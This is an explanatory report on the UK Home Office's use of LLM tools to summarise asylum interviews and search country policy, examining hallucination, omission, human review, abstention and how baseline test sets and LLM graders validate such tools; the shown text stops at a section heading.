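# Human Review and Validation of Baseline Conversations as Safeguards for AI Tools in Administrative Decisions

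## How AI tools enter administrative decisions, and what the safeguards are

In an administrative decision, a public body applies a law or policy to one person's case, for example to decide whether they receive asylum, a disability benefit, a visa or a licence. An official gathers evidence, decides what happened, identifies the rule that applies, reaches an outcome and writes down the reasons. The person affected can often appeal to a tribunal. Much of this work is reading, and since 2024 the UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, has used large language models (LLMs) for part of it. LLMs are systems trained on text that generate new text in response to an input.

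The Home Office uses two AI tools in asylum cases. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) turns the transcript of a claimant's interview into a short summary. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat tool that answers officials' questions about conditions in a claimant's country by summarising the Home Office's own country notes. Ministers defend both tools by pointing to tests, staff training and the official who makes the decision. How much protection these safeguards give depends on where in a case the tool is used and what kind of mistake it makes there.

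### Tools that decide, recommend or supply text

Some software makes the decision itself. If a benefits system stops a payment as soon as a recorded income passes a limit, no official has looked at the case, and perhaps none will unless the claimant complains. Other software proposes an outcome for an official to accept or reject. One example is the Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool. The ICO, the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, has handled a request for the information that caseworkers see when IPIC makes a "recommendation". Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, a study for the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, also describes a tool that flags possible sham marriages with a red or green light.

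ACS and APS supply text but do not recommend whether an official should grant or refuse a claim. The Home Office relies heavily on this distinction. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) states that the tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". In *Asylum*, a written parliamentary answer, Norris (2026), Minister of State at the Home Office, said that decision-makers cannot use either tool by itself to decide a claim. In June 2026 Norris again told Parliament that AI does not make asylum decisions.

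The Home Office piloted ACS in two eight-week phases in 2024, and APS from October to December of that year. APS had reached every asylum decision-making unit by July 2025, according to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's report, *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026). ACS followed in April 2026, though the exact day is unclear. In two parliamentary answers dated 28 April, Norris said in one that ACS was operational as of 27 April and in the other that it was not yet operational.

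The department's evaluation says that ACS uses a large language model but does not name it. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* identifies the model behind both tools as OpenAI's GPT-4o, running on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry platform. The group's earlier briefing, *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), named GPT-4.

### One claim, from interview to appeal

Suppose a man called Yonas claims asylum because soldiers in his country are looking for him. Before an official interviews him, she can ask APS about his country. In the pilot, APS users saved about 37 minutes per case, roughly 12 of them while preparing for the interview.

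The interview comes next, in what Tuckett describes as a standard two-hour slot, though the Home Office replied that a newer model allows up to three hours where necessary. His inspectors examined 102 case files and found, among other faults, interviews in which officials had not properly explored material facts. The Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* cites an audit by the UN refugee agency, reported in March 2026, that linked problems in interviews to the quality of decisions. So the transcript can be a poor record of Yonas's story before any AI tool processes it. Norris told Parliament that the Home Office does not use AI software to transcribe interviews.

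Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. ACS condenses Yonas's transcript into a summary so that the official can quickly get back into the case. In the pilot, the summaries did not include references to the relevant places in the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the tool technically simple. An official who doubted a sentence therefore had to search the transcript for its basis.

She also needs the policy on his country. The Home Office (2025) guidance on asylum interviews requires staff to refer to the relevant country policy and information notes, which describe conditions in a country and how officials should approach claims from it. She might ask APS whether army deserters face prison there, and APS writes an answer from the notes. Because the notes themselves summarise other material, Open Rights Group complains that APS produces "summaries of summaries". The Home Office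 says it designed APS so that officials still need to open the full note.

Next she writes the decision letter, giving her reasons. The Home Office has described ACS and APS as tools for summarising and searching, so the letter should be her own work. However, ZurZeit's *Großbritannien*, an article in a partisan Austrian magazine, quotes Tuckett as reporting signs that staff had improperly used Copilot and ChatGPT, two general-purpose chatbots, in decision letters and interviews.

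If she refuses the claim, Yonas can appeal. The Home Office will not have told him that an LLM summarised his interview, because it gives claimants no details of the tools it uses. If an error in the summary carried into the decision, he would think the official had made it. The tribunal judge may be reading generated text too. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges are approved to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to outline cases, summarise bundles of evidence and build timelines, but are told not to use it for the analysis. A backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals puts considerable pressure on them to use it.

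### How supplied text shapes a decision

ACS and APS are arguably mere aids. The official must read all the evidence before she decides, as Norris told Parliament in April 2026. If she reads it with full attention, a faulty summary should do little harm, because she will know more about the case than the summary contains. The pilot interviews support this view. None of the ACS users interviewed felt that the summary had influenced a decision, or that it could, since it replaced no stage of the process.

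But people are not very reliable judges of what has influenced them, and the time savings are hard to explain if the tool changes nothing. Officials using ACS got through transcripts 23 minutes faster than colleagues without it, a saving of about a third. Part of the saving may come from finding their place in a long document more quickly, but part presumably comes from skipping passages or reading them less closely because they already had the gist.

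Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a policy briefing published through SOAS University of London, argue that a human signature on the final decision does not address this, because the tools generate the text that the official reads first. They add that caseworkers are not required to check the output against the source. This and the minister's statement could both be true, because an official can read every page of a file without comparing the summary with the transcript. In Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*, Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove also raised the concern that the human in the loop may be deciding based on inaccurate information.

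Even a perfect reading of the file would not remove the influence of APS before the interview. Suppose the official asks APS about Yonas's country, and the answer leaves out the risk to deserters' relatives. She doesn't think to ask him about his family, so what he would have told her never enters the transcript, and she won't find it however carefully she reads the file.

In his answer of 13 April, Norris wrote that AI provides "insightful information that further informs outcomes", which concedes that an AI summary can influence a decision. A bad summary can therefore influence one too. How often that happens and whether the official notices are still in dispute, but both can be measured.

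### Fabrication, distortion and omission

Suppose Yonas's transcript contains the following account. Soldiers came to his brother's shop in March and asked for Yonas. They came back in May and beat his brother. Yonas had been to two meetings of an opposition party. He left the country in June.

A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is output that states something the source does not support. "Soldiers detained the claimant for two days in March" would be a fabrication because there is no mention of a detention in the transcript. Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system* relays a concern from Chiusi's study that a generated summary may add information absent from the original material.

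A distortion changes the meaning of something in the source. "The claimant was an active member of an opposition party" is a distortion, because he said only that he had gone to two meetings. The source doesn't support this sentence either, so the line between distortion and fabrication is blurry. The distinction is still useful because a distortion can be harder to catch. An official who searches the transcript for the detention finds nothing, but one who searches for the party finds the meetings and may be reassured.

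An omission occurs when the output leaves out a fact from the source that matters to the decision. The summary covers the visit in March, the party and the departure, but leaves out the beating in May. Every summary leaves things out, so someone has to judge whether a missing fact matters enough to the claim to count as an omission. Omissions are the hardest of these errors to notice from the summary alone, because there is no suspicious sentence to check against the source.

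An error that makes a claim look stronger can also hurt the claimant. The invented detention makes Yonas's case look stronger at first. But if the official carries it into her notes and he later says that nobody ever detained him, he appears to have changed his story. Pickup and Nollet's guidance on contesting refusals has a separate heading, under credibility, for discrepancies arising from Home Office interviews.

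Published figures do not separate these errors. Specialists removed 9% of the ACS summaries from the pilot, and the Home Office grouped them together as inaccurate or missing information.

### The safeguards

Developers can try to prevent errors by adjusting the LLM itself, known as model training, or by rewriting the prompt. A prompt is the text given to an LLM, including the developer's standing instructions and the user's input. Before release, developers can test the tool on ordinary exchanges with known acceptable answers. They can also test it on invalid prompts, which it should not answer as written because they are meaningless, outside its scope or missing needed information, and on misleading prompts, which contain a false assumption or push towards a wrong answer. A good response to either kind is often abstention, in which the tool outputs a refusal or "I don't know" instead of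 an answer.

Once the tool is in use, one safeguard is human review, in which an official examines the output before relying on it. Staff training is supposed to teach officials how to do this, and specialists can check samples of live output for errors that officials let through. The law also imposes duties on review, testing and notice.

A baseline conversation is a test exchange with a known acceptable answer. For APS, it might be a question about military service in a particular country, together with the points from the country note that any acceptable answer must contain. Users don't converse with ACS in the ordinary sense, so its baseline would be a transcript and a list of facts that the summary must include and get right. Validation means running the tool on the whole set and comparing its output with the acceptable answers. The developers do this before release and again after each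 change to the model, the prompt or the documents the tool searches, so that they can tell when a change has broken an answer that used to pass.

It is hard to establish whether the Home Office maintains a fixed set of baseline conversations for testing ACS or APS. When a member of Parliament asked about benchmarking and validation methods, Norris said that officials in the pilots' test and comparison groups had logged their cases and that specialists had reviewed every ACS summary before use. He did not mention a fixed set of test exchanges. Elsewhere he cited "user acceptance testing", in which future users try out a tool before release to see whether it does what they need. That could include baseline conversations, or it could consist only of brief, informal trials. Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office has refused to explain how it tests the tools for quality assurance and has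 disclosed its data protection impact assessments only in redacted form. In a separate dispute over the pilot evaluation, the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) upheld the department's refusal to release the information requested.

People often defend a tool by listing its safeguards together, as though they all supported one claim. They support different ones. Better model training may make an error less likely, and testing may show developers what to fix. Human review is supposed to catch the errors that remain. Some invented numbers show why these need separate evidence. Out of 1,000 summaries, 60 are faulty, and officials recognise 45 of the 60. Their detection rate is 75%, and the other 15 faulty summaries pass. The residual error rate, meaning the share of all outputs that are faulty and still pass review, is

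residual error rate = share of outputs that are faulty × (1 − detection rate)

which gives 6% × 25%, or 1.5%. Now suppose that developers halve the number of faulty summaries to 30. Officials meet fewer errors, come to trust the tool and recognise only 15. The other 15 still pass, exactly as many as before. This is a way for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what it fails to flag, to cancel a real improvement in the tool.

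Justifying a claim that an error *cannot* occur usually requires a restriction built into the tool's design. For example, a search tool that only displays passages copied word for word from the country notes cannot invent a passage, though it can still fail to find the right one. ACS and APS generate new text, so they have no such guarantee.

In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the Home Office makes sure that caseworkers do not receive ACS summaries with inaccurate or missing information. Norris, replying for the department, began with the "human in the loop" principle, under which decision-makers "cannot" use the tool to decide a claim. Officials could follow that rule fully and still read a summary that omits an important event, such as a beating in May.

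## Whether model training can eliminate the tools' errors

If ACS never produced a faulty summary, officials' ability to spot faults would hardly matter. Model training aims to reduce the share of outputs that are faulty. Some theorists claim to have proved that no amount of training can bring that share to zero. Others reply that a model can avoid all false statements if it can decline to answer. Both sides are mostly discussing fabrication. But a summary that leaves out the beating of Yonas's brother contains no false statement, so a model proven never to fabricate could still make this error.

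### How a model writes a summary

Software around the LLM first assembles the prompt. For ACS, the prompt is the developer's instructions plus Yonas's transcript. For a policy question, a search program typically picks passages from the country notes and adds them to the official's question. The software then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness that favours more probable tokens, and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the software picks a token that marks the end of the output.

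Norris told Parliament that ACS uses an LLM to "extract and summarise information". "Extract" is a little misleading, because the model generates every word of the summary, even where the words match the transcript. The generation process doesn't compare finished sentences with the transcript, though developers can add that check as a separate step. Without it, the transcript affects the summary only by shifting the probabilities of the words the model generates.

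Suppose the summary so far reads "Soldiers came to the shop in March and". A good model gives most of the probability to continuations in which they ask for Yonas. But in its training texts, soldiers who come looking for someone often detain somebody, so "detained" gets some probability too. If the software picks "detained", the next calculation includes that word, which makes "him for two days" quite likely. A fabrication can therefore arise even if the training data contains no false documents.

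Distortion often comes from compression. Yonas went to two meetings of an opposition party, which a model can shorten to "active member of an opposition party" because the phrase is common and sounds close enough. A model can also omit facts without making a wrong step. When the instructions ask for something short, it can write a fluent paragraph about the March visit, the meetings and the departure, and leave out everything else.

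Fabrications made this way tend to look plausible. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Anthropic's model Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops. Claude's summary said the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study was qualitative and did not look at memory. Illingworth noticed the error only because he had co-written the paper, and he points out that a figure like 27% makes a sentence seem as if someone has checked it.

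### Generating a statement and judging it

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent explanation of these errors. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, whose model reportedly runs both Home Office tools. The paper starts with pretraining, the stage in which developers adjust a model until it gives high probability to the text of a large corpus. It shows that this stage would produce errors even if every document in the corpus were true.

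Their argument connects writing to a yes-or-no test. Take a set of plausible statements, some of them valid (V) and the rest errors (E). Half of the test items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. For each item, the question is "Is it valid?" Any language model can take this test. If it gives an item a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, that counts as a yes, and otherwise it counts as a no. The model's misclassification rate on the test, err_IIV (for "Is-It-Valid"), puts a floor under err, the rate at which it generates errors:

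err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

The second term is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is usually small because there are many more possible errors than valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to its "yes" items and how often those items occur in the source of the training text.

The floor exists because a calibrated model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead to errors in its output. It can give an error a probability above the threshold, and then it will sometimes output that error. Or it can give valid statements a probability below the threshold. Because the model is calibrated, it gives the below-threshold items the same total probability as they have in the training source. The valid items among them are too few, and their probabilities too low, to account for much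 of that total, so most of it falls on errors. The factor of 2 arises because each kind of failure affects only half of the test.

For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If a calibrated model misclassifies 10% of the test items, it must generate errors at least 19.5% of the time.

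### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are also the clearest example of when the test is hard, because nothing else about a person predicts the date. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Santosh Vempala linked such errors to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The 2025 paper extends the result to prompts and to "I don't know" responses.

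Suppose a training set has ten sentences that each give someone's birthday. Amina's appears four times, Boris's three times, and Chen's, Dalia's and Emeka's once each. The singleton rate, which is the share of sentences about people who appear only once, is therefore 30%. Alan Turing's estimation method uses this rate as the rough chance that the next birthday question will be about someone who isn't in the set. Every training sentence gives a date, so a model fitted to the set will answer with a date even when the person is new to it, and that date will be right about once in 365 times. The model should therefore get roughly 30% of its answers wrong.

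Ten sentences are far too few for the actual theorem, which holds with probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. With N = 10, the third term is about 1,500%, so the floor is meaningless. With 100 million examples, the term shrinks to about 1.5%, and a calibrated model must err at least 18% of the time if the singleton rate is 20%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to the floor. In this example, a known method would err at most about 20.1% of the time.

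The facts of Yonas's case appear nowhere in the training data, but they are all in the prompt. The bound for one-off facts covers answers from memory, so it gives no error rate for ACS. The general inequality still applies if "valid" means supported by the transcript, but the misclassification rate could be far lower when the evidence is in the prompt.

A model can make errors even when the prompt contains everything it needs to answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The answer is one, but in ten trials the model returned "2" or "3". They attribute this mainly to the model being a poor fit for the task, because it processes tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that generates intermediate reasoning before its answer, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

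APS is closer to the birthday case. If its search finds the right passage, the answer is in the prompt. If the search fails and the model answers anyway, it relies on its training data, where the prison term for desertion in a small country could easily appear only once.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers adjust pretrained models before release, partly to reduce fabrication. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models work against this. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so abstaining is never the best option, however low the model's chance of being right. For example, a model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 points by guessing and zero by abstaining.

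"Why Language Models Hallucinate" found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined used right-or-wrong scoring, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give that answer partial credit, but may still score it below a fair answer that contains a fabrication.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions of existing tests. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

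p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. With 75% it costs three, although the paper prints two by mistake.

The incentive to guess clearly exists, but it is less clear how much of the fabrication in current models comes from it. Kalai and colleagues make their argument without an experiment that isolates its effect. A department can also recreate the incentive on a small scale. If developers keep changing a tool's prompt to get more acceptable answers on a test set, and the test gives no credit for abstaining, they will tend to end up with a prompt that makes the tool guess.

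### Is hallucination inevitable?

The strongest claim is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), which concludes that LLMs used as general problem solvers will inevitably hallucinate. The paper defines hallucination as any disagreement between an LLM and a "ground truth" function that gives the correct output for every input. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the proof to diagonalization, a technique from the theory of computation.

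Every possible LLM can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and so can every possible input. If the correct output for each input is defined as something that the LLM with the same number does not output, then every LLM is wrong about at least one input. More training doesn't help, because the trained model was already on the list.

The argument is sound but a weak basis for predictions about ACS. It guarantees that each model has at least one bad input, using a truth function built to make that model fail. It gives no reason to think that a faithful summary of an asylum interview is such a function, or that the bad inputs come up often. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar point, as its title indicates. A model can be wrong about infinitely many inputs even if the chance of anyone ever typing one of them is tiny.

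*Innovation* (2026), a paper on the framework that Kalai and Vempala introduced, points out that the framework defines a "fact" as a statement that the source of the training documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it generates something that Wikipedia lacks. By that standard, an accurate summary of Yonas's interview would be a hallucination, because no training document contains his story. But an official wants to know whether the summary matches the transcript.

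Kalai and colleagues reject the general claim that fabrication is inevitable. They describe a system that never fabricates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Their floor on errors allows this because the system is badly calibrated, which makes δ large. The floor matters most for base models, which have only been pretrained. Further training can make a model less calibrated, as OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show, and ACS and APS presumably use a model that has had such training.

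So fabrication is avoidable in principle. The taxonomy paper assumes it is unavoidable and concludes that external aids and human intervention are indispensable. They may well be, but proof that a model will sometimes fail is not evidence that the person checking it will notice the errors.

### What abstention costs

The system with the database and the calculator avoids fabrication, but it is so limited that it is almost useless. A practical tool has to decide how confident it must be before answering, and a hypothetical example shows the consequences. Suppose officials ask a policy search tool 1,000 questions. It has a 95% chance of answering each of 700 questions correctly, a 70% chance for each of another 200, and a 30% chance for each of the remaining 100.

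| The tool answers if its chance of being right is | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Questions unanswered | Unanswered, but would have been right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything at all | 1,000 | 165 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 50% | 900 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Above 90% | 700 | 35 | 300 | 170 |

Going from the first policy to the last removes 130 wrong answers, but also 170 right ones, and 35 wrong answers remain. A stricter threshold would remove those too, but the tool would then answer nothing. The example also assumes that the tool's probabilities are accurate. If they aren't, the tool will abstain on the wrong questions. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical results that show a similar tradeoff. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

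This trade-off might be worthwhile for APS. When the tool doesn't answer a question, the official has to consult the country note, which she should probably open anyway. But that takes time, and the Home Office has the tool to save time. A department that sets the threshold high enough to be safe might lose most of that saving.

Abstaining is harder for ACS, because nobody asks it a question that it could answer with "I don't know". It could refuse to summarise a whole transcript, which would be safe but would usually discard a lot of good text because of one doubtful passage. It could also drop only the sentences it isn't sure of, but if one of those is about the beating in May, dropping it causes the omission, and a reader can't see that anything is missing. It would be better for the summary to flag the doubt explicitly, for example with "the transcript is unclear about what happened in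 May", so that the official knows where to look.

Even that only works when the model is unsure, and many omissions have nothing to do with uncertainty. The model may consider it highly probable that the beating happened and still leave it out of the summary in favor of other material. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a longer text as an error when it contains one or more falsehoods, so their formal theory would not count this omission, or even a blank page, as an error.

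### Retrieval, citations and further model training

Retrieval means searching approved documents and putting the relevant passages into the prompt, so that the model needn't rely on its training data. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which this reduced fabrication. They also caution that search does not fully solve the problem, because training that rewards guessing still encourages the model to guess when the search finds nothing useful.

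Retrieval can also introduce new omissions. Suppose the country note discusses deserters in one chapter and reprisals against their relatives in another, and the official asks only about deserters. The search may return only the first chapter. Even if the model summarises that chapter flawlessly, its answer will omit the risk to Yonas's brother. Further training of the model can't fix this, because the model never received the missing passage.

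Citations make a summary faster to check. If each sentence of an ACS summary linked to a page of the transcript, an official who doubted the two-day detention could look it up in seconds. The pilot version lacked such references. However, a cited page may not support the sentence, and a model can generate a false reference as easily as a false fact unless other software checks that the reference exists. Citations also don't point to information that the summary omits.

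Further model training is the broadest and least predictable of these remedies. Kalai and colleagues report that several methods, including ones that adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers, have reduced fabrication, particularly the repetition of common misconceptions. But they also cite work by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues in which training a model on new information at first lowered the fabrication rate and later increased it. This finding suggests that a department that trained APS's model on the country notes might make the tool worse, and that putting the current note into the prompt is probably safer.

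### Long transcripts

A summary of a 50-page transcript may also be less faithful to some parts than to others. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*. They generated summaries with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two Llama 3.1 models and two Mixtral models, mostly from news stories and scientific articles in five or ten parts. For the longest texts, which averaged about 88,000 words, they reused existing summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored each summary against each part of its source with MiniCheck, an automatic checker.

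Summaries were often more faithful to the beginning and end of the input than to the middle. Moving the most important documents to the middle made the summaries less faithful. Adding documents also made them less faithful at first, but beyond a certain point faithfulness improved again because the summaries followed the end of the input more closely.

Wan and colleagues distinguished faithfulness from coverage, meaning how much of the summary comes from each part of the source text. Omissions would show up as low coverage, and earlier work they cite, by Mathieu Ravaut and colleagues, found that models also draw less on the middle of a text. If Yonas describes the beating halfway through a two-hour interview, a summary may be more likely to leave it out or get it wrong.

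The obvious fixes for a developer to try with a long transcript were disappointing. Instructing the models to focus on particular parts of the input helped moderately. Dividing the input, summarising the pieces and merging the results made the summaries less faithful, as did updating a running summary piece by piece.

Across eight datasets with human ratings, MiniCheck reached a balanced accuracy of 63.3%, where random guessing would get 50%. A checker based on GPT-4o reached 64.1% overall, ranging from 52.2% on one set of news stories to 80.1% on medical papers. Its accuracy also shifted by up to 7.8 points when Wan and colleagues rearranged the documents. A checker like this can reveal a trend over hundreds of summaries, but a department that used it to clear individual ACS summaries would let many faulty ones through. None of the datasets consisted of asylum interviews, so the size of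 the effect in ACS is unknown.

### The same transcript, summarised twice

Because the software picks tokens with some randomness, the same prompt can produce different outputs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Such disagreement suggests that the model is guessing, and some detection methods work by comparing repeated answers. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because a model that leaves out the same fact every time, such as a beating, will produce summaries that agree and are all faulty. Developers can reduce the randomness, but this mostly makes the model repeat the same error more consistently.

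An official sees only one summary. If the model omits a beating in 10% of runs, a single test run has a 90% chance of missing the omission, while a hundred runs would almost certainly reveal it. If the model omits it in 1% of runs, a hundred runs still have a 37% chance of missing the problem. Even if a hundred runs show no omission, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

In October 2026 Illingworth reconstructed the prompt that the Home Office had refused to publish, sat the interview himself and ran the prompt a hundred times to show how the output changes (*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, 2026). His exercise can't supply an error rate for ACS because he did not test the Home Office's own prompt, and a different instruction about length or relevance could change which facts the summary keeps. But the Home Office could run the same exercise on its real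 prompt with invented transcripts, at little cost and without exposing any claimant's data.

ACS may also change over time, which is separate from variation between runs. Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy* warns that model updates, prompt adjustments or infrastructure changes can alter the tool, even if it learns nothing from the transcripts it processes. After such a change, a hundred runs from April would be poor evidence about a summary produced in September.

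### Why newer models don't settle the matter

OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-4o, which Open Rights Group says both tools use. A low fabrication rate for one of the newest models therefore does not show that ACS is now about as good.

But an error rate applies only to the model, prompt and kind of document it was measured on. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 come from the same company, yet one miscounted the Ds that the other counted correctly. When Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation in May 2025, without web search, it gave a false one. A newer model might answer correctly, but that would not help an official whose tool runs on GPT-4o. The older results from Wan and colleagues are more relevant to ACS than many later ones because GPT-4o was among the models they tested.

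If the Home Office moved to a newer model, fabrication might well become rarer. The department would still have to measure omission separately, and its pilot results would no longer describe the tool in use.

Those results were already weak evidence, partly because the ACS figure combines different errors. For APS, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned, found only a measure of users' confidence. Five percent of users were not confident in the tool's accuracy, but the share of APS answers that were actually wrong could be well above or below that.

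## Validating a fixed set of baseline conversations

To find out how many APS answers are wrong, someone has to run the tool on a set of baseline conversations and count the failures. Software can do most of this testing. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, uses a program called *govuk-chat-evaluation* to run similar tests on its own chatbot.

People still have to choose the questions, write the reference answers, decide how to score the output, set a pass mark and decide which changes to the tool require a rerun. Little is public about the Home Office's own tests, so the best examples are GOV.UK Chat, GDS's chatbot for the public, and CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark led by the Open Data Institute, a research organisation in London. Both concern questions about government rules, which is close to what APS does but rather far from what ACS does.

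### Choosing the questions

Questions from real use have the wording and mix of topics that the tool will have to handle. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked GOV.UK Chat about 26,000 questions in two pilots. But a new tool has no logs, and even large logs contain few examples of rare questions.

Experts can fill those gaps. An asylum lawyer writing questions for APS would probably include the risk to deserters' relatives, which an official might never think to ask about. But a set full of hard questions gives a poor estimate of how often the tool fails in ordinary use, so it makes sense to report a separate score for the experts' questions.

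A cheaper option is to have an LLM write the questions. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) gave text from 2,781 gov.uk pages to the model Qwen 2.5 72B, which generated questions and answers for imagined people of different ages, incomes and education. Synthetic questions tend to be stiff, so they based the phrasing on posts from Reddit and other forums. The result was 22,066 question-answer pairs. They generated nine pairs per page, so a topic with many pages gets many questions, even if people rarely ask about it. Average accuracy over the set is therefore not the accuracy a typical user would experience.

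The team must also choose between testing single questions and whole conversations. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), a help page, explains that the chatbot uses earlier messages as context, and that clearing them makes answers to a new question more accurate. Testing only standalone questions could therefore overstate the tool's accuracy. Suppose an official asks APS about deserters and then types "and their families?". The tool has to work out whose families she means, and an error in its first answer can carry over into the second. Conversations are harder to script, though, because a sensible follow-up depends on the previous answer. In its web pilot, GDS scored both 419 conversations and 1,084 separate question-answer pairs.

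### Writing the reference answers

A reference answer can be a model paragraph or a checklist. GDS pairs questions with an "ideal answer", according to the record of GOV.UK Chat that DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, published in October 2025. For ACS, a checklist would probably work better. The checklist for Yonas's transcript would require mention of the visit in March, the beating in May, the two meetings and the departure in June, and forbid any mention of a detention. Reviewers can use a checklist to count omissions, but only of facts that its author realised mattered. If two specialists write their lists separately and then settle the differences, the score depends less on one person's judgement.

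The expected answers can be wrong too. In CitizenQuery-UK, the same model wrote the questions and the expected answers. Three people twice reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, less than half a percent of the set. The scoring method then treats every expected answer as a perfect statement of what gov.uk says.

Even a correct reference answer can go out of date. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a study by the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact, included a question about financial support for asylum seekers. Some chatbots gave a weekly rate of £8.86, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report on the study by the Turkish news outlet TRT Haber. A test that still used the old rate as its reference answer would pass those chatbots and fail one that gave the current rate. Linking each reference answer to its source passage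 makes it easier to see which answers need rewriting when the source changes.

### Running each question more than once

Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. One question was when England last won a major football trophy. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Several chatbots gave that answer on some days and 2022 on others, so a test on a single day could have recorded either one.

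A team that runs each baseline ten times should count every failure instead of taking a majority vote. If ACS leaves the beating out of four of the ten summaries of a transcript, the baseline would still pass by majority vote, despite a 40% failure rate.

The settings should also match the live tool's. Majithia and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, to zero. This makes a test easier to repeat but would hide much of the variation in a tool that runs at a higher temperature.

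### Expert graders and LLM graders

Running 300 questions ten times each produces 3,000 answers. At three minutes per answer, an expert would need 150 hours to grade them, and would have to start again after the next change. An LLM can grade them far faster. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) explains that the chatbot's developers use LLM graders to help compare versions, while content designers and subject experts assess samples of the output.

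CitizenQuery-UK shows how LLM grading works in detail. An LLM splits the tool's answer into short claims, having already split the reference answer into short facts. It then judges whether the reference supports each claim. The score combines two fractions:

precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

recall = supported claims / facts in the reference, capped at 1

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

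Suppose the reference on deserters contains four facts, and the tool's answer makes five claims, three of which the reference supports. Precision is then 60%, recall is 75%, and the score is 0.67.

This formula can miss omissions because it counts the tool's supported claims, not the reference facts those claims cover. An answer could say in four slightly different ways that deserters go to prison, leave out the risk to their relatives, and still get a perfect score.

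Some of the results also look too good. Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers contained, on average, almost 17 more claims than the reference answers had facts. Yet half of its answers scored 0.92 or higher, which requires the grader to have found at least 86% of the claims supported. The average reference answer is only about 500 characters long, which seems too short to support that many different claims. Human checkers rarely found overlapping claims, which suggests that the grader was generous.

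That grader was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of the models under test. Majithia and colleagues warn that its score may be inflated because LLM graders may favour their own output. They compared 100 outputs from the grading steps with human judgement and report strong agreement on whether claims were supported, but give no agreement rate for that step.

Graders can also be too harsh. The developer's blog post *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025) reports that an automatic grader often marked good answers as wrong, seemingly because they differed in length from the reference answers.

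Even moderate grading errors can hide a large change in the tool's failure rate. If 5% of answers are faulty, and the LLM grader catches 80% of those but also fails 10% of the good ones, it will report a failure rate of 13.5% (4% + 9.5%). If developers then cut the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to 10.7%. Experts can correct for this by regrading a random sample that includes answers the grader passed, because checking only the failures would not reveal the faulty answers it missed.

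### Setting the pass mark
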